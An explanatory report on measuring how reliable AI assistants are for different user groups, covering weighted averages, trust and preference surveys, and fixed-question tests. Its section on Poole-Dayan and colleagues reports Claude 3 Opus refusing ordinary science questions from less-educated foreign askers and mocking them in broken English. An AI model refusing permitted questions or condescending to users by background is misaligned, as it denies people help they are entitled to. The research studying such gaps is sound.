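# Measuring How Reliable AI Assistants Are for Different Groups of Users

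## What is reliability for a user group, and how can an average hide a gap?

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in conversation. Its reliability is how often it gives a user a correct answer or completes the user's task. Developers usually report reliability as an aggregate score, a single number such as 93% accuracy that covers all users or all test questions. A user group is a set of users who share a trait such as language, dialect, education, age or country. An assistant with 93% accuracy overall may reach 95% for one group and 75% for another. Disaggregated evaluation means measuring and reporting performance separately for each group.

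A gap in reliability differs from prejudice in what an assistant writes. An assistant may never disparage a group and still get that group's questions wrong more often. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, a survey of how developers and outside researchers report on AI models, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) use "disparate performance" for unequal results across groups and put stereotypes and demeaning associations under a separate heading.

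### Trust, satisfaction, reliance and reliability

Suppose two parents, Anna and Samuel, each have a child with a fever. The children weigh the same, and both parents ask the same assistant how much of a liquid medicine to give. Anna writes in her native English, while Samuel writes in English he learned as an adult. The assistant gives Anna the correct dose but tells Samuel to give twice that amount. Both replies are quick, polite and sound equally confident, but equally confident replies may not be equally accurate. The agreement between confidence and accuracy is called calibration.

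Afterwards both parents give the assistant five stars, which measures satisfaction, or how pleased they were. Both also say in a survey that they believe its answers about medicine, which measures trust. They differ in reliance, which is whether a person accepts an answer or acts on it instead of checking or rejecting it. Anna compares the figure with the leaflet in the box before she pours, while Samuel pours at once. Reliability is the only one of the four that depends on whether the dose was right, so the average satisfaction here is perfect even though half of the answers are dangerous.

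The distinction between trust and reliance is older than chatbots and comes from research on autopilots and factory controls. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In their account, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and that intention leads to reliance only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic system and still not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because doing so takes more effort than it saves. People can also rely on automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators, by contrast,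 rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, apply the distinction to AI advice. Over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, as Samuel did, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Reliance is appropriate when a person can tell good advice from bad and acts on the difference. They reviewed 22 experiments that measured this with objective data and concluded that trust scores do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. A user who accepts everything from a very accurate system will do well on most tasks, but is only complying and has no protection when the system is wrong. The same habit does more harm in a group that receives more wrong answers.

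Users can even rely more on a source they trust less. In think-aloud sessions and interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students considered human teaching staff more credible than AI systems but relied more on the AI, partly because social barriers kept them from asking a person. This was a qualitative study of students, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent use of generative AI, concludes that a trust score, whether high or low, cannot establish good judgment. Good judgment depends on whether the user's trust changes with evidence about performance and whether their action fits the risk of the task.

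Samuel's position is common among people with health questions. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) points out that people who look for health information generally lack the medical knowledge to verify a model's output. For them, the real decision may be whether to ask an assistant such a question at all. A five-star rating from someone who could not have noticed an error is weak evidence that the answer was correct.

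Preference votes have a similar weakness. On LMArena, a public website, visitors compare two models' replies side by side and vote for the better one, and a leaderboard ranks the models by these votes. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 135,634 of the site's judgments on 53 models from April to July 2025. More than 1,000 prompts were bare greetings such as "hi there", to which the models often gave nearly identical replies, yet voters still picked a winner 79% of the time. The paper also cites earlier research in which such votes favored replies that seemed helpful but did little to ensure that they were factually correct.

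### Right, wrong and refused

Measuring reliability requires sorting the assistant's responses. For factual questions, the simplest categories are correct answers, wrong answers and refusals. A refusal is a response in which the assistant declines to answer, for example by telling the parent to call a pharmacist and giving no figure. Refusals need their own category because the parent still has no dose, but also has no false one and knows that the question is still open. Declining is sometimes the best possible response, as with a drug that only a doctor should dose, but it can also withhold ordinary help that another user receives.

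The choice of bin can create or erase a gap. Take two groups that each ask 100 questions:

- Group A gets 90 correct answers, 5 wrong answers and 5 refusals.
- Group B gets 70 correct answers, 5 wrong answers and 25 refusals.

If a refusal counts as a failure, accuracy is 90% for A and 70% for B, a gap of 20 points. If the evaluator drops refusals and scores only the attempted questions, accuracy is 94.7% for A and 93.3% for B, a gap of 1.4 points. If a refusal counts as an acceptable response, both groups score 95% and there is no gap. All three results come from the same 200 responses. Readers learn almost nothing about the two groups from one of these results unless they know how refusals were counted, so it is safest to publish the numbers of correct, wrong and refused responses for each group.

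Older AI systems had a similar problem. A face-identification program can only identify a face that a detection program has already found. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, warn that a test using only photographs with detected faces will miss any gap between groups in how often faces are detected. Similarly, scoring an assistant only on the questions it attempts will miss any gap in how often it attempts each group's questions.

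### The arithmetic of an average

The overall error rate is a weighted average of the groups' error rates:

overall error = sum over groups of (share of users × error rate)

The overall error rate is E = Σ w_g e_g, where w_g is group g's share of all users, e_g is the error rate in that group, and the shares add up to 1. This assumes that everyone asks the same number of questions. If users in some groups ask more than users in others, w_g should be the group's share of questions instead. Estimating e_g is simple in principle. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard method, which is to split the test data by group and compute the same measure, such as the fraction of correct answers, for each group.

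Let 90% of an assistant's users have an error rate of 5% and the other 10% an error rate of 25%. Then

E = 0.90 × 5% + 0.10 × 25% = 4.5% + 2.5% = 7%.

If 10,000 users ask one question each, they get 700 wrong answers. The large group of 9,000 people gets 450 of them, and the small group of 1,000 gets 250. The small group is a tenth of the users but gets more than a third of the errors. The overall error rate of 7% is close to the large group's 5% but far below the small group's 25%.

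A small group can have a much higher error rate than the average. No term in the sum can be negative, so w_g e_g can never exceed E, and a group's error rate can be as high as E divided by w_g. If the overall error rate is 7%, a group that makes up a tenth of users could have an error rate of up to 70%, and a group that makes up 7% of users or less could get only wrong answers. Barocas and colleagues give the extreme case, in which 90 of 100 test items belong to group A and 10 to group B. The system gets every A item right and every B item wrong, so its overall accuracy is 90%.

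Now the developer updates the assistant. Errors fall from 5% to 4% in the large group and rise from 25% to 30% in the small one:

E = 0.90 × 4% + 0.10 × 30% = 3.6% + 3.0% = 6.6%.

The average has improved. Per 10,000 users, the large group gets 90 fewer wrong answers and the small group gets 50 more, a net reduction of 40. Because the large group is nine times the size of the small one, a one-point drop in its error rate offsets a rise of up to nine points in the small group's. The small group's error rate could therefore have risen to 34% before the average returned to 7%. A developer who releases every update that lowers the overall error rate would release this one in good faith.

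Updates to real language models do have uneven effects. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examines five updates within model families, plus the step from Llama 2 to Llama 3, on six benchmarks. It finds that a new version can raise average accuracy while getting some questions wrong that the old version got right. These losses are by question, so they harm a user group only if its members ask more of the affected questions.

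Evidence by group comes from speech recognition, software that turns speech into text. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems from 2021 to 2025 on recordings of many varieties of English. It measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. In one dataset, the rate for speakers with an accent from Nkore, a Ugandan language, rose by 65 percentage points from one system to the next, while the increases for mainstream US English were much smaller. The two systems came from different companies, OpenAI and Meta, and were not versions of a single product. Still, the comparison shows that a newer system can be far worse for one group and still work fairly well for the group that most tests represent.

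Weighting by users is a choice, and other choices reverse the verdict on the imaginary update.

| Measure | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, large group (90% of users) | 5% | 4% |
| Error rate, small group (10% of users) | 25% | 30% |
| Average weighted by users | 7% | 6.6% |
| Average with equal weight for each group | 15% | 17% |
| Error rate of the worst-served group | 25% | 30% |

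If each group counts equally, the error rate is (5% + 25%) / 2 = 15% before the update and (4% + 30%) / 2 = 17% after it. If only the worst-served group counts, the error rate rises from 25% to 30%. The assistant became less reliable by both measures, even though the user-weighted average error rate fell.

Which figure to use depends on the question. The user-weighted average is the right one for predicting how many wrong answers the assistant will give overall. The equal-weight average counts small groups as much as large ones, but it depends on how the analyst defines the groups. If the analyst splits the large group into two halves, each with 5% errors, the equal-weight average before the update drops from 15% to 11.7%, although no answer has changed. That split doesn't change the worst-group figure. But the worst-group figure leaves out everyone else, and if the analyst has tested only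 a few members of some group, that group may come out worst by chance. Metzger and colleagues chose the worst-served accent in each dataset as their measure and describe this focus as common in research on fairness in machine learning. None of these three numbers can replace the first two rows of the table.

A group's share of a test set may not match its share of the public. In the LMArena data, Jung and colleagues found that about 30% of the prompts were on programming and AI topics, which they attribute to an excess of software developers and AI practitioners among the voters. Speech research has starker cases, such as VoxPopuli, a collection of recordings for training and testing that has 29 hours of accented English in a corpus of 1,800 transcribed hours. A system could fail on all 29 hours with little effect on its average over the corpus.

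### Where disaggregated evaluation came from

Reporting results by group is a long-standing practice outside computing. Barocas and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration requires clinical trials to report results separately by race, gender and age. Researchers had also been testing face recognition by group since the early 2000s, but *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) made the practice famous in AI. It tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that label a photographed face as male or female. Existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a new one from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled the skin-type labels.

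In the tests of April and May 2017, overall error rates ranged from 6.3% for Microsoft to 12.1% for IBM, but from 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and no higher than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Breaking the results down by one trait at a time would have understated the problem. Microsoft's program had an error rate of 10.7% for women and 12.9% for darker-skinned people, but 20.8% for darker-skinned women, an intersectional group defined by both traits. Buolamwini and Gebru also looked at the South African portraits alone, which had consistent lighting and pose, to check whether poorer photographs from some countries explained the result. On these portraits, Microsoft's program made no mistakes on men or lighter-skinned women but mislabeled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women.

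Their figures also show how much the weights affect the average. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new test set, and with that share the formula above reproduces Microsoft's 6.3% overall error. In IJB-A, a US government test set that Buolamwini and Gebru examined, their share was 4.4%, and lighter-skinned men made up 59.4%. Combining the same four group error rates in IJB-A's proportions would give an overall error of about 2.2%, just over a third of the 6.3% figure, even though the program would be no more accurate for any group.

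*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The systems transcribed interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers, using 2,141 audio snippets from each group matched by age, gender and length. The average word error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. At those rates, if one in ten of a service's users were Black and the rest white, its overall error rate would be about 0.21, close to the rate for white speakers alone.

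Even a group average can hide how often the software fails members of that group. If a transcript is useless when more than half its words are wrong, then 23% of the Black speakers' snippets produced useless transcripts, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers'. That rate is about fourteen times as high for Black speakers, though their average error rate is less than twice as high. Koenecke and colleagues traced the gap to the part of the software that models sound, because the gap was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases.

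The systems they tested are long out of date, but the problem persists. Metzger and colleagues found a statistically significant narrowing of the accent gap between 2021 and 2025 in only two of eight sets of recordings. In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026), Mojarad and Tang tested five speech recognition models on more than 10,000 utterances. Larger or better-trained versions of a model made fewer errors overall, but they did not consistently reduce the extra errors associated with two features of African American English, one of which is leaving out "is", as in "she happy".

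Herlihy and colleagues credit the term "disaggregated evaluation" to a 2021 paper by Barocas and colleagues, although that paper refers to earlier work on model cards, short documents that accompany a model and describe its performance. The 2021 paper's main contribution was a list of the decisions behind any such evaluation. Evaluators must decide whether to prove that a gap exists or find its cause. They must choose when to test (before or after release), what to test (the whole system or one component) and where to test it (in a laboratory or in real use). They must also choose the groups, the source of the data and how to handle other factors that affect performance. Each decision can change the result. For example, poor lighting harms face detection more for people with darker skin, so a test in good light will understate the gap. Outside researchers may have more credibility than a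 developer's own team, but they can usually only give the system inputs and observe its outputs. Barocas and colleagues judged that most well-known evaluations were exploratory, giving good reason to look closer but not conclusive proof.

All of this history comes from systems with narrow tasks, where each photograph had one expected label and each recording had one correct transcript. A conversational assistant gets open questions with many acceptable answers, and no fixed test set covers what people ask it. Its answers also depend on how the user writes. Two groups can therefore differ in the questions they ask (a mix effect) as well as in the answers they get to the same question.

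## What do trust and satisfaction surveys tell us about groups, and what do they miss?

Anyone who has used an assistant can rate it, but checking its answers requires an answer key or an expert. Ratings are therefore easy to collect and cover far more people than accuracy tests do. Two recent studies break such ratings down by group. In one, people in 47 countries reported whether they trust AI. In the other, people in the US and the UK chose which of two AI models they preferred.

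### Asking people whether they trust AI

The University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG run a series of surveys on public attitudes to AI. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports the fourth survey, which appears to be the latest. 48,340 people in 47 countries completed it online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025.

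The researchers measured trust with seven questions, answered on a scale from "completely unwilling" to "completely willing". These included how willing people were to "rely on information or content provided by an AI system", to share personal information with such a system, and to trust it in general. The researchers counted anyone who was at least "somewhat willing" as willing to trust AI.

By that measure, 46% of people were willing to trust AI, 35% were unwilling and 19% were neutral. The share willing to trust it was 39% in advanced economies and 57% in emerging ones, and ranged from 25% in Finland to 79% in Nigeria. The University of Melbourne's press summary, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, describes more than half of people as unwilling to trust AI, which is true only if the neutral 19% count as unwilling.

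The researchers asked each person about one of four randomly assigned subjects: generative AI (the category that includes assistants), AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI in general. The headline figure of 46% covers all four. Only about a quarter of respondents answered about generative AI, and 44% of them were willing to trust it, compared with 52% of those asked about AI in healthcare.

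The researchers did not check whether any AI system had given anyone a correct answer. The survey's closest measure of reliability was a question about bad experiences, which went only to people with some experience of their assigned type of AI. Of these, 54% said they had experienced or observed inaccurate outcomes. This figure can't be turned into an error rate, because people can't report mistakes they never noticed, and someone who saw one mistake in two years of daily use gives the same "yes" as someone who sees mistakes every day.

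Trust can also change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In the 17 countries surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people had learned more about what AI can and cannot do. That is plausible, but alarming news coverage could have had the same effect, and the survey cannot separate the two explanations.

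Newer surveys have the same limits because they also measure attitudes to AI, which may not match how well it works for the people who hold them. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, September 2026) reported Gallup results from 37 countries, where optimism about AI outweighed concern but trust and adoption varied widely. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (Ipsos, 2026) found that excitement and nervousness were about equally common worldwide, often in the same people.

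### Asking people which model they prefer

A rating given straight after a conversation more closely reflects the assistant's actual performance. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports such ratings from the HUMAINE project. The three researchers work at Prolific, which recruits paid research participants. They recruited 23,404 people in the US and the UK, divided into 22 groups by country, age, ethnicity and political affiliation.

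Each participant chose a topic and sent messages to two anonymous models at once. After at least three turns, the participant picked the better model or declared a tie on task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, and "Trust, Ethics & Safety", and then did the same for the models overall. The study covered 28 models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model that Google has since replaced, came first overall.

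The ranking depended on who was voting, especially on their age. Petrova and colleagues compared each model's rank within each group with its overall rank. The average difference was 2.8 places across age groups, 1.5 across political groups and 1.3 across ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it dropped from second to tenth between the same age groups.

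These differences in preference don't show that Magistral Medium gave older people more wrong answers, because the paper doesn't describe any check of the answers against facts. Participants also chose their own topics, so the age groups may have been judging different kinds of conversation. Even when two people read the same pair of correct answers, they can prefer different ones because one is shorter or more formal.

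Of the five questions, only "Trust, Ethics & Safety" explicitly covered reliability, along with transparency and ethical conduct. People called it a tie 65% of the time, compared with 10% for the overall winner, so they often preferred one model without rating it more trustworthy. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may be similarly safe, or that an ordinary chat may give people little chance to judge.

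The design also hides one kind of gap, however many people take part. To turn votes into rankings, Petrova and colleagues use a statistical model in which the chance that A beats B depends on A's advantage. Leaving out a scaling factor, it is

advantage of A = (skill of A − skill of B) + (group adjustment for A − group adjustment for B).

A group adjustment is how much more or less a group, such as people over 55, likes a model than the average voter does. Each group's estimate also draws on everyone else's votes, a technique called partial pooling. If all 28 models gave people over 55 ten more wrong answers per hundred than they gave younger people, and older voters noticed every one, those voters would think less of every model. But their adjustments for the models would all fall by the same amount, so the group's ranking would not change. Paired votes can therefore show which assistant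 a group likes best, but not whether every assistant serves that group badly.

### Errors that raters do not notice

If users complain only about the errors that they notice, then

rate of complaints = error rate × share of errors noticed.

Suppose one group gets wrong answers 5% of the time and notices 80% of them, while another gets wrong answers 20% of the time and notices 20% of them. Both groups complain about 4% of answers, so their ratings look equally good even though the second group's error rate is four times as high. This pattern is likely wherever users, like Samuel, cannot check the answers themselves.

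In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) compared what people ask for with what they choose. They used PRISM, a 2024 dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries described how an AI model should behave and then talked with several models. Truthfulness was the most common request, from 49% of people, and no other quality reached 25%. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale then checked the facts in a random sample of 50 conversations. Most of the conversations were about recommendations, feelings or opinions, but 12 responses contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error.

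Most of the errors were easy to believe, such as a number that was slightly off or an invented book title attributed to a real author. Two were about health, including an underestimate of deaths from pregnancy in the US. In two cases, the user picked the option with the most mistakes.

Ratings depended heavily on what users already knew or believed. One user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up. Another asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and dismissed the correct replies as propaganda. Users can therefore rate a false answer highly or a true one poorly.

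Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale call this very small check exploratory. They found errors in nine of 12 responses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 91%. They counted a whole response as wrong if it contained a single error. They also spent at most 30 minutes on each claim and treated it as probably unsubstantiated if they found no reputable source in that time, so a few of the "errors" may have been true. The models are now old, and the researchers did not split the results by user group. The check is good evidence that people sometimes prefer the less accurate answer, but it is too limited to estimate how often they do so today or which groups do it most.

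Style can make errors harder to notice. Petrova and colleagues summarize a 2024 paper by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo as finding that human ratings give too little weight to factual errors and are biased by an assertive tone. HUMAINE provides newer evidence that people, especially older people, find style easier to judge than substance. Every age group declared a tie in only 17% to 20% of comparisons on communication style. On task performance and reasoning, ties rose from 32% among people aged 18 to 34 to 39% among those aged 55 and over. Experiments are needed to test whether a confident tone also changes what people do with a wrong answer.

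Asking more detailed questions doesn't necessarily help. Before the main study, Petrova and colleagues had 514 people rate six models on 30 qualities, one of which was accuracy. They had expected separate factors for how well a model did its task and how well it reasoned, but the estimated correlation between the two was 1.006. A real correlation cannot exceed 1, so the analysis could not separate the two factors. People who liked a model on one quality tended to like it on most of the others. A high score for "accuracy" in such a survey may mostly reflect a good overall impression.

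### Users who leave before the survey

A company that surveys its current users will miss the people who stopped using the product. If one group has more bad experiences, more of its members leave, and those who remain are the ones the assistant worked for. The table shows two imaginary groups of 1,000 new users, in which three quarters of the dissatisfied users leave before the survey.

| | Group A | Group B |
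|---|---|---|
| New users | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Dissatisfied | 100 | 400 |
| Dissatisfied users who leave | 75 | 300 |
| Users left to survey | 925 | 700 |
| Satisfied, among all new users | 90% | 60% |
| Satisfied, among those surveyed | 97% | 86% |

The real gap is 30 points, but the survey shows a gap of only about 11. The survey also overstates overall satisfaction, since 92% of those surveyed are satisfied, compared with 75% of all new users. If every dissatisfied user left before the survey, both groups would score 100%. Thumbs-up buttons in an app have the same problem, because people who have stopped using the app don't press them.

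Surveys of the general public, like the Melbourne and KPMG survey by Gillespie and colleagues, can reach people who have quit. HUMAINE avoids much of the problem by paying people to finish a conversation with models they didn't choose. But both studies took place online with people who had signed up to answer questions, so they miss everyone else. Gillespie and colleagues had trouble reaching enough people over 65 in eight countries. Their samples in emerging economies also had too many university graduates, who made up 87% of the sample in India. The differences between countries remained when they adjusted for age and education, but this adjustment assumes that the few less-educated people who answered the survey resemble the many who did not.

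A company can look for this effect by using its records to compare the share of each group that stops using the assistant, and by sending its survey to some of the people who left. People also leave because of price or a better competitor, so a high departure rate is only a reason to investigate further.

### Does an answer mean the same thing in every group?

Suppose people in two countries trust AI equally, but in one of them it is polite to agree with survey statements. That country will have a higher trust score. A survey question has measurement invariance if people with the same level of trust tend to give the same answer regardless of group. Without it, a difference between two groups' scores may come from how they use the scale.

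The usual test treats trust as a hidden quantity that several questions measure imperfectly. For each question in each group,

answer = intercept + loading × trust + noise.

The loading is how much the answer rises when trust rises by one unit. The intercept is the expected answer when trust is zero, and it is higher in a group that habitually picks higher answers. If average trust is 4 in both countries and the loading is 1, intercepts of 0 and 0.5 produce average answers of 4 and 4.5, a gap that comes entirely from how people answer.

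Analysts fit this equation to all the groups together and make it stricter in stages. They first check that the same questions belong together in every group (configural invariance). Next they require each question to have the same loading in every group (metric invariance). If the equation still fits the data about as well, they can compare how strongly trust is linked to something else, such as use, in each group. Finally they require the intercepts to be equal too (scalar invariance). They can safely compare average trust between groups only if the equation still fits about as well after this step. A common rule of thumb is that the comparative fit index, a score whose best value is 1, should fall by no more than 0.01 at each stage. If a single question fails, analysts can let its loading or intercept vary between groups and rely on the other questions for the comparison.

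Gillespie and colleagues had professional translators put the survey into each country's main languages and had different translators turn it back into English to catch changes in meaning. They also reported Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer related questions, which was high for every scale. But alpha stays high if everyone in a country answers every question one step higher, and even a perfect translation doesn't stop local habits of politeness from affecting answers. The researchers mention no test of measurement invariance in their methods appendix.

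This could greatly affect the comparison between emerging and advanced economies, where the gap in trust is 18 points. Across the whole survey, 19% of people were neutral. If a similar share in emerging economies felt neutral but chose "somewhat willing" out of politeness, that alone could produce a gap of this size. But politeness is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because people who choose high answers to everything should also report more concern about AI's risks, and concern was almost the same in both sets of countries, at 78% in emerging economies and 79% in advanced ones. Some of the gap in trust is therefore probably real, though how much is uncertain.

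Paired comparisons avoid part of this problem, because a generous rater is generous to both models. A smaller version remains, because some groups may declare ties more readily than others. In HUMAINE, ties for the overall winner rose from 9.7% in the youngest age group to 12.5% in the oldest, but the statistical model applies the same tendency to tie to everyone on each question.

### What surveys show that accuracy tests cannot

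An accuracy test covers only the questions that people ask the assistant. If an assistant is right 95% of the time for two groups, but half of the second group distrusts it and never uses it, the test will show no gap even though the second group gets far less out of the assistant. A survey of the public would reach those non-users, and researchers could ask them why they stay away.

Gillespie and colleagues found that people who trust AI more also use it more. The correlation is 0.48, which when squared means that differences in trust go along with about 23% of the variation in use. This doesn't prove that trust leads to use, because the survey asked about both at the same time and people may come to trust a tool because they use it. The researchers warn against drawing causal conclusions from their data.

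Non-users' own explanations suggest that distrust keeps some of them, but not most, from using AI. Of the employees surveyed, 27% never deliberately used AI at work. Among these, 58% said AI was not helpful, needed or used in their job, and 12% (about 3% of all employees surveyed) said they did not trust it. In several rich countries, including the US and Australia, 15% to 20% of non-users cited distrust.

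Surveys can also show what people distrust about AI systems. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, 65% of people believed that AI systems give accurate and helpful output, but only 52% believed that the systems are safe and ethical to use. Someone who worries about privacy may avoid an assistant however accurate it becomes. Users' opinions are also the best evidence about an assistant's tone and whether it treats them with respect.

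Trust figures are much more useful alongside accuracy figures for the same people. Only a quarter of Finns are willing to trust AI. Their caution is sensible if assistants make more mistakes in Finnish, but if assistants answer their questions as well as anyone else's, many Finns may be missing out on a tool that would help them. Accuracy also needs to be checked for Nigerians, 79% of whom are willing to trust AI.

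## Does the same question get a worse answer when the asker or the wording changes?

In a fixed-question test, researchers keep the question and its correct answer the same, change one thing about the asker or the wording, and check whether the model still answers correctly. Comparing error counts from each group's real conversations would be unfair, because groups ask different questions.

### How a fixed-question test works

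A typical test has five steps:

1. Choose several hundred questions that have the same correct answer whoever asks, such as science exam questions.
2. Put each question to the model with nothing added. These responses are the control.
3. Put each question to the model again with one change. This may be an identity cue, which is text that tells the model something about the asker, such as "I left school at 15". It may also be a change of wording, such as a translation into Spanish.
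4. Mark every response as correct, wrong or refused.
5. Compare the totals with the control.

Each question serves as its own comparison, so

change in accuracy = share of questions gained − share of questions lost.

A question is gained if the model gets it right only with the cue, and lost if it gets it right only without the cue. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly in the control. With the cue it loses 40 of those and gains 10 others, so its accuracy falls from 90% to 87%. McNemar's test, a standard check for whether such a change is due to chance, uses only the 50 questions whose results changed. If the cue had no effect, gains and losses should be about equally common, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 10 would occur less than once in 10,000 tests.

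A language model may answer the same prompt differently on different tries, so some answers switch between right and wrong even without a cue about the asker. Careful researchers therefore run each prompt several times. A cue also makes the prompt longer, so if accuracy falls, the model may have reacted to the asker's identity or merely to the extra text. A second control, which replaces the cue with irrelevant text of about the same length, can separate these effects.

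Because every imaginary asker asks the same questions, the test has no mix effect. But it measures the effect of one cue, not the gap between real groups. People who left school at 15 rarely say so, and they may word their questions differently or ask about other things.

### Biographies in front of exam questions

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, used short biographies as the cue. The paper appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in March 2026 but first circulated in 2024, so the models it tested are old: OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's much smaller Llama 3 8B. The test used 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, a collection of science exam questions.

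The main experiment had four fictional askers. Dr. Sharon Williams is a Harvard-trained neuroscientist from Boston, and Dr. Anika Patel is an astrophysicist from Mumbai who writes imperfect English. Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, has little schooling and likes fishing and fixing old cars. Alexei, from a Russian village, also has little schooling and the same hobbies, but he speaks English as a foreign language.

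On TruthfulQA, all three models gave significantly fewer correct answers to the less educated askers and the non-native speakers than they gave with no biography. The SciQ results were more mixed. Claude did clearly worse for the less educated askers. Llama 3 did worse for Alexei, but only by a loose standard that chance alone would meet in one comparison in ten. GPT-4's small drops were not statistically significant. MIT News' *Study*, the university's summary of the paper, overstates the SciQ results by reporting significant drops for all three models on both sets of questions.

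A second experiment used biographies that matched closely except for education and country. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and questions | No biography | US, high education | Iran, high education | US, low education | Iran, low education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 80.4 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
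| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.1 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 48.4 | 45.7 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |

GPT-4 showed no significant change in any of these comparisons. Claude's accuracy fell for less educated askers, and far more for the Iranian than for the American. Llama 3 lost 12 to 23 points on SciQ with every biography, and it did worse for the highly educated American than for the less educated one. On TruthfulQA, it did better with a biography than without. This pattern looks more like a small model's reaction to extra text than a penalty for poor education, but the experiment didn't test that explanation by adding irrelevant text of similar length.

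In a third experiment, Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared men and women from the US, Iran and China. They adapted the highly educated askers' biographies from real doctoral students' web pages. With these biographies, GPT-4's and Llama 3's scores hardly changed. Claude scored 2 to 6 points lower for the Iranians than with no biography, but 3 to 4 points higher on TruthfulQA for the Chinese askers. With less educated versions, every model's SciQ score fell for every country. GPT-4 lost 2 to 3 points, Llama 3 lost 12 to 15, and Claude lost 3 to 4 for Americans and 11 to 16 for Iranians and Chinese. The less educated biographies affected GPT-4's scores for Americans and Iranians in this experiment but not in the second, so the exact wording of a biography matters as well as the traits it describes.

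Claude also refused less educated foreign askers more often, declining 10.9% of their questions, compared with 3.61% when no biography was given and 3.01% for less educated Americans. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused less educated foreigners no more often than they refused askers with no biography. One SciQ question was about which type of bomb releases an unusually large share of its energy as heat. Claude answered it correctly ("nuclear") when no biography was given, but when the asker was a less educated Russian, it said it was not comfortable discussing explosives and suggested fishing or folk music instead. Among Claude's refusals to less educated askers, 43.74% contained condescending or mocking language, some of it in imitation broken English, compared with less than 1% for highly educated askers.

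Refusals probably explain much of Claude's fall in accuracy. For the five less educated Iranian and Chinese biographies with exact scores, its accuracy was about 11 points lower than with no biography, averaged over both sets of questions. Its refusal rate for less educated foreigners was about 7 points higher. The two averages may not cover exactly the same biographies, but Claude's extra refusals appear to have been at least as common as its extra wrong answers.

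Poole-Dayan and colleagues list several limits of their study. People don't usually put a biography in front of a question, although a product with memory may supply similar information about them. A language model wrote most of the biographies, and such models tend to produce caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effects. All the questions were in English. The researchers also chose countries where they expected unequal treatment, partly because of what they had noticed in earlier use, so the results for Iran are weak evidence about foreign users in general.

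### Do newer models still do this?

Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, ran a similar test on six models, including the more recent Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. They used five sets of factual questions and put a description of the asker before each question. Some descriptions suited the question, while others came at random from a large collection, so an aspiring shipbroker might ask about the history of biology.

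A random description cut the accuracy of Claude 3 Sonnet, the oldest Claude model in the test, from 87.6% to 60.0% on the trivia set. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell only from 92.8% to 92.3%, and DeepSeek-R1 stayed at 93.3%. On biomedical research questions, however, all six models did significantly worse with a random description, with losses from 3 points for DeepSeek-R1 to 22 for Claude 3 Sonnet.

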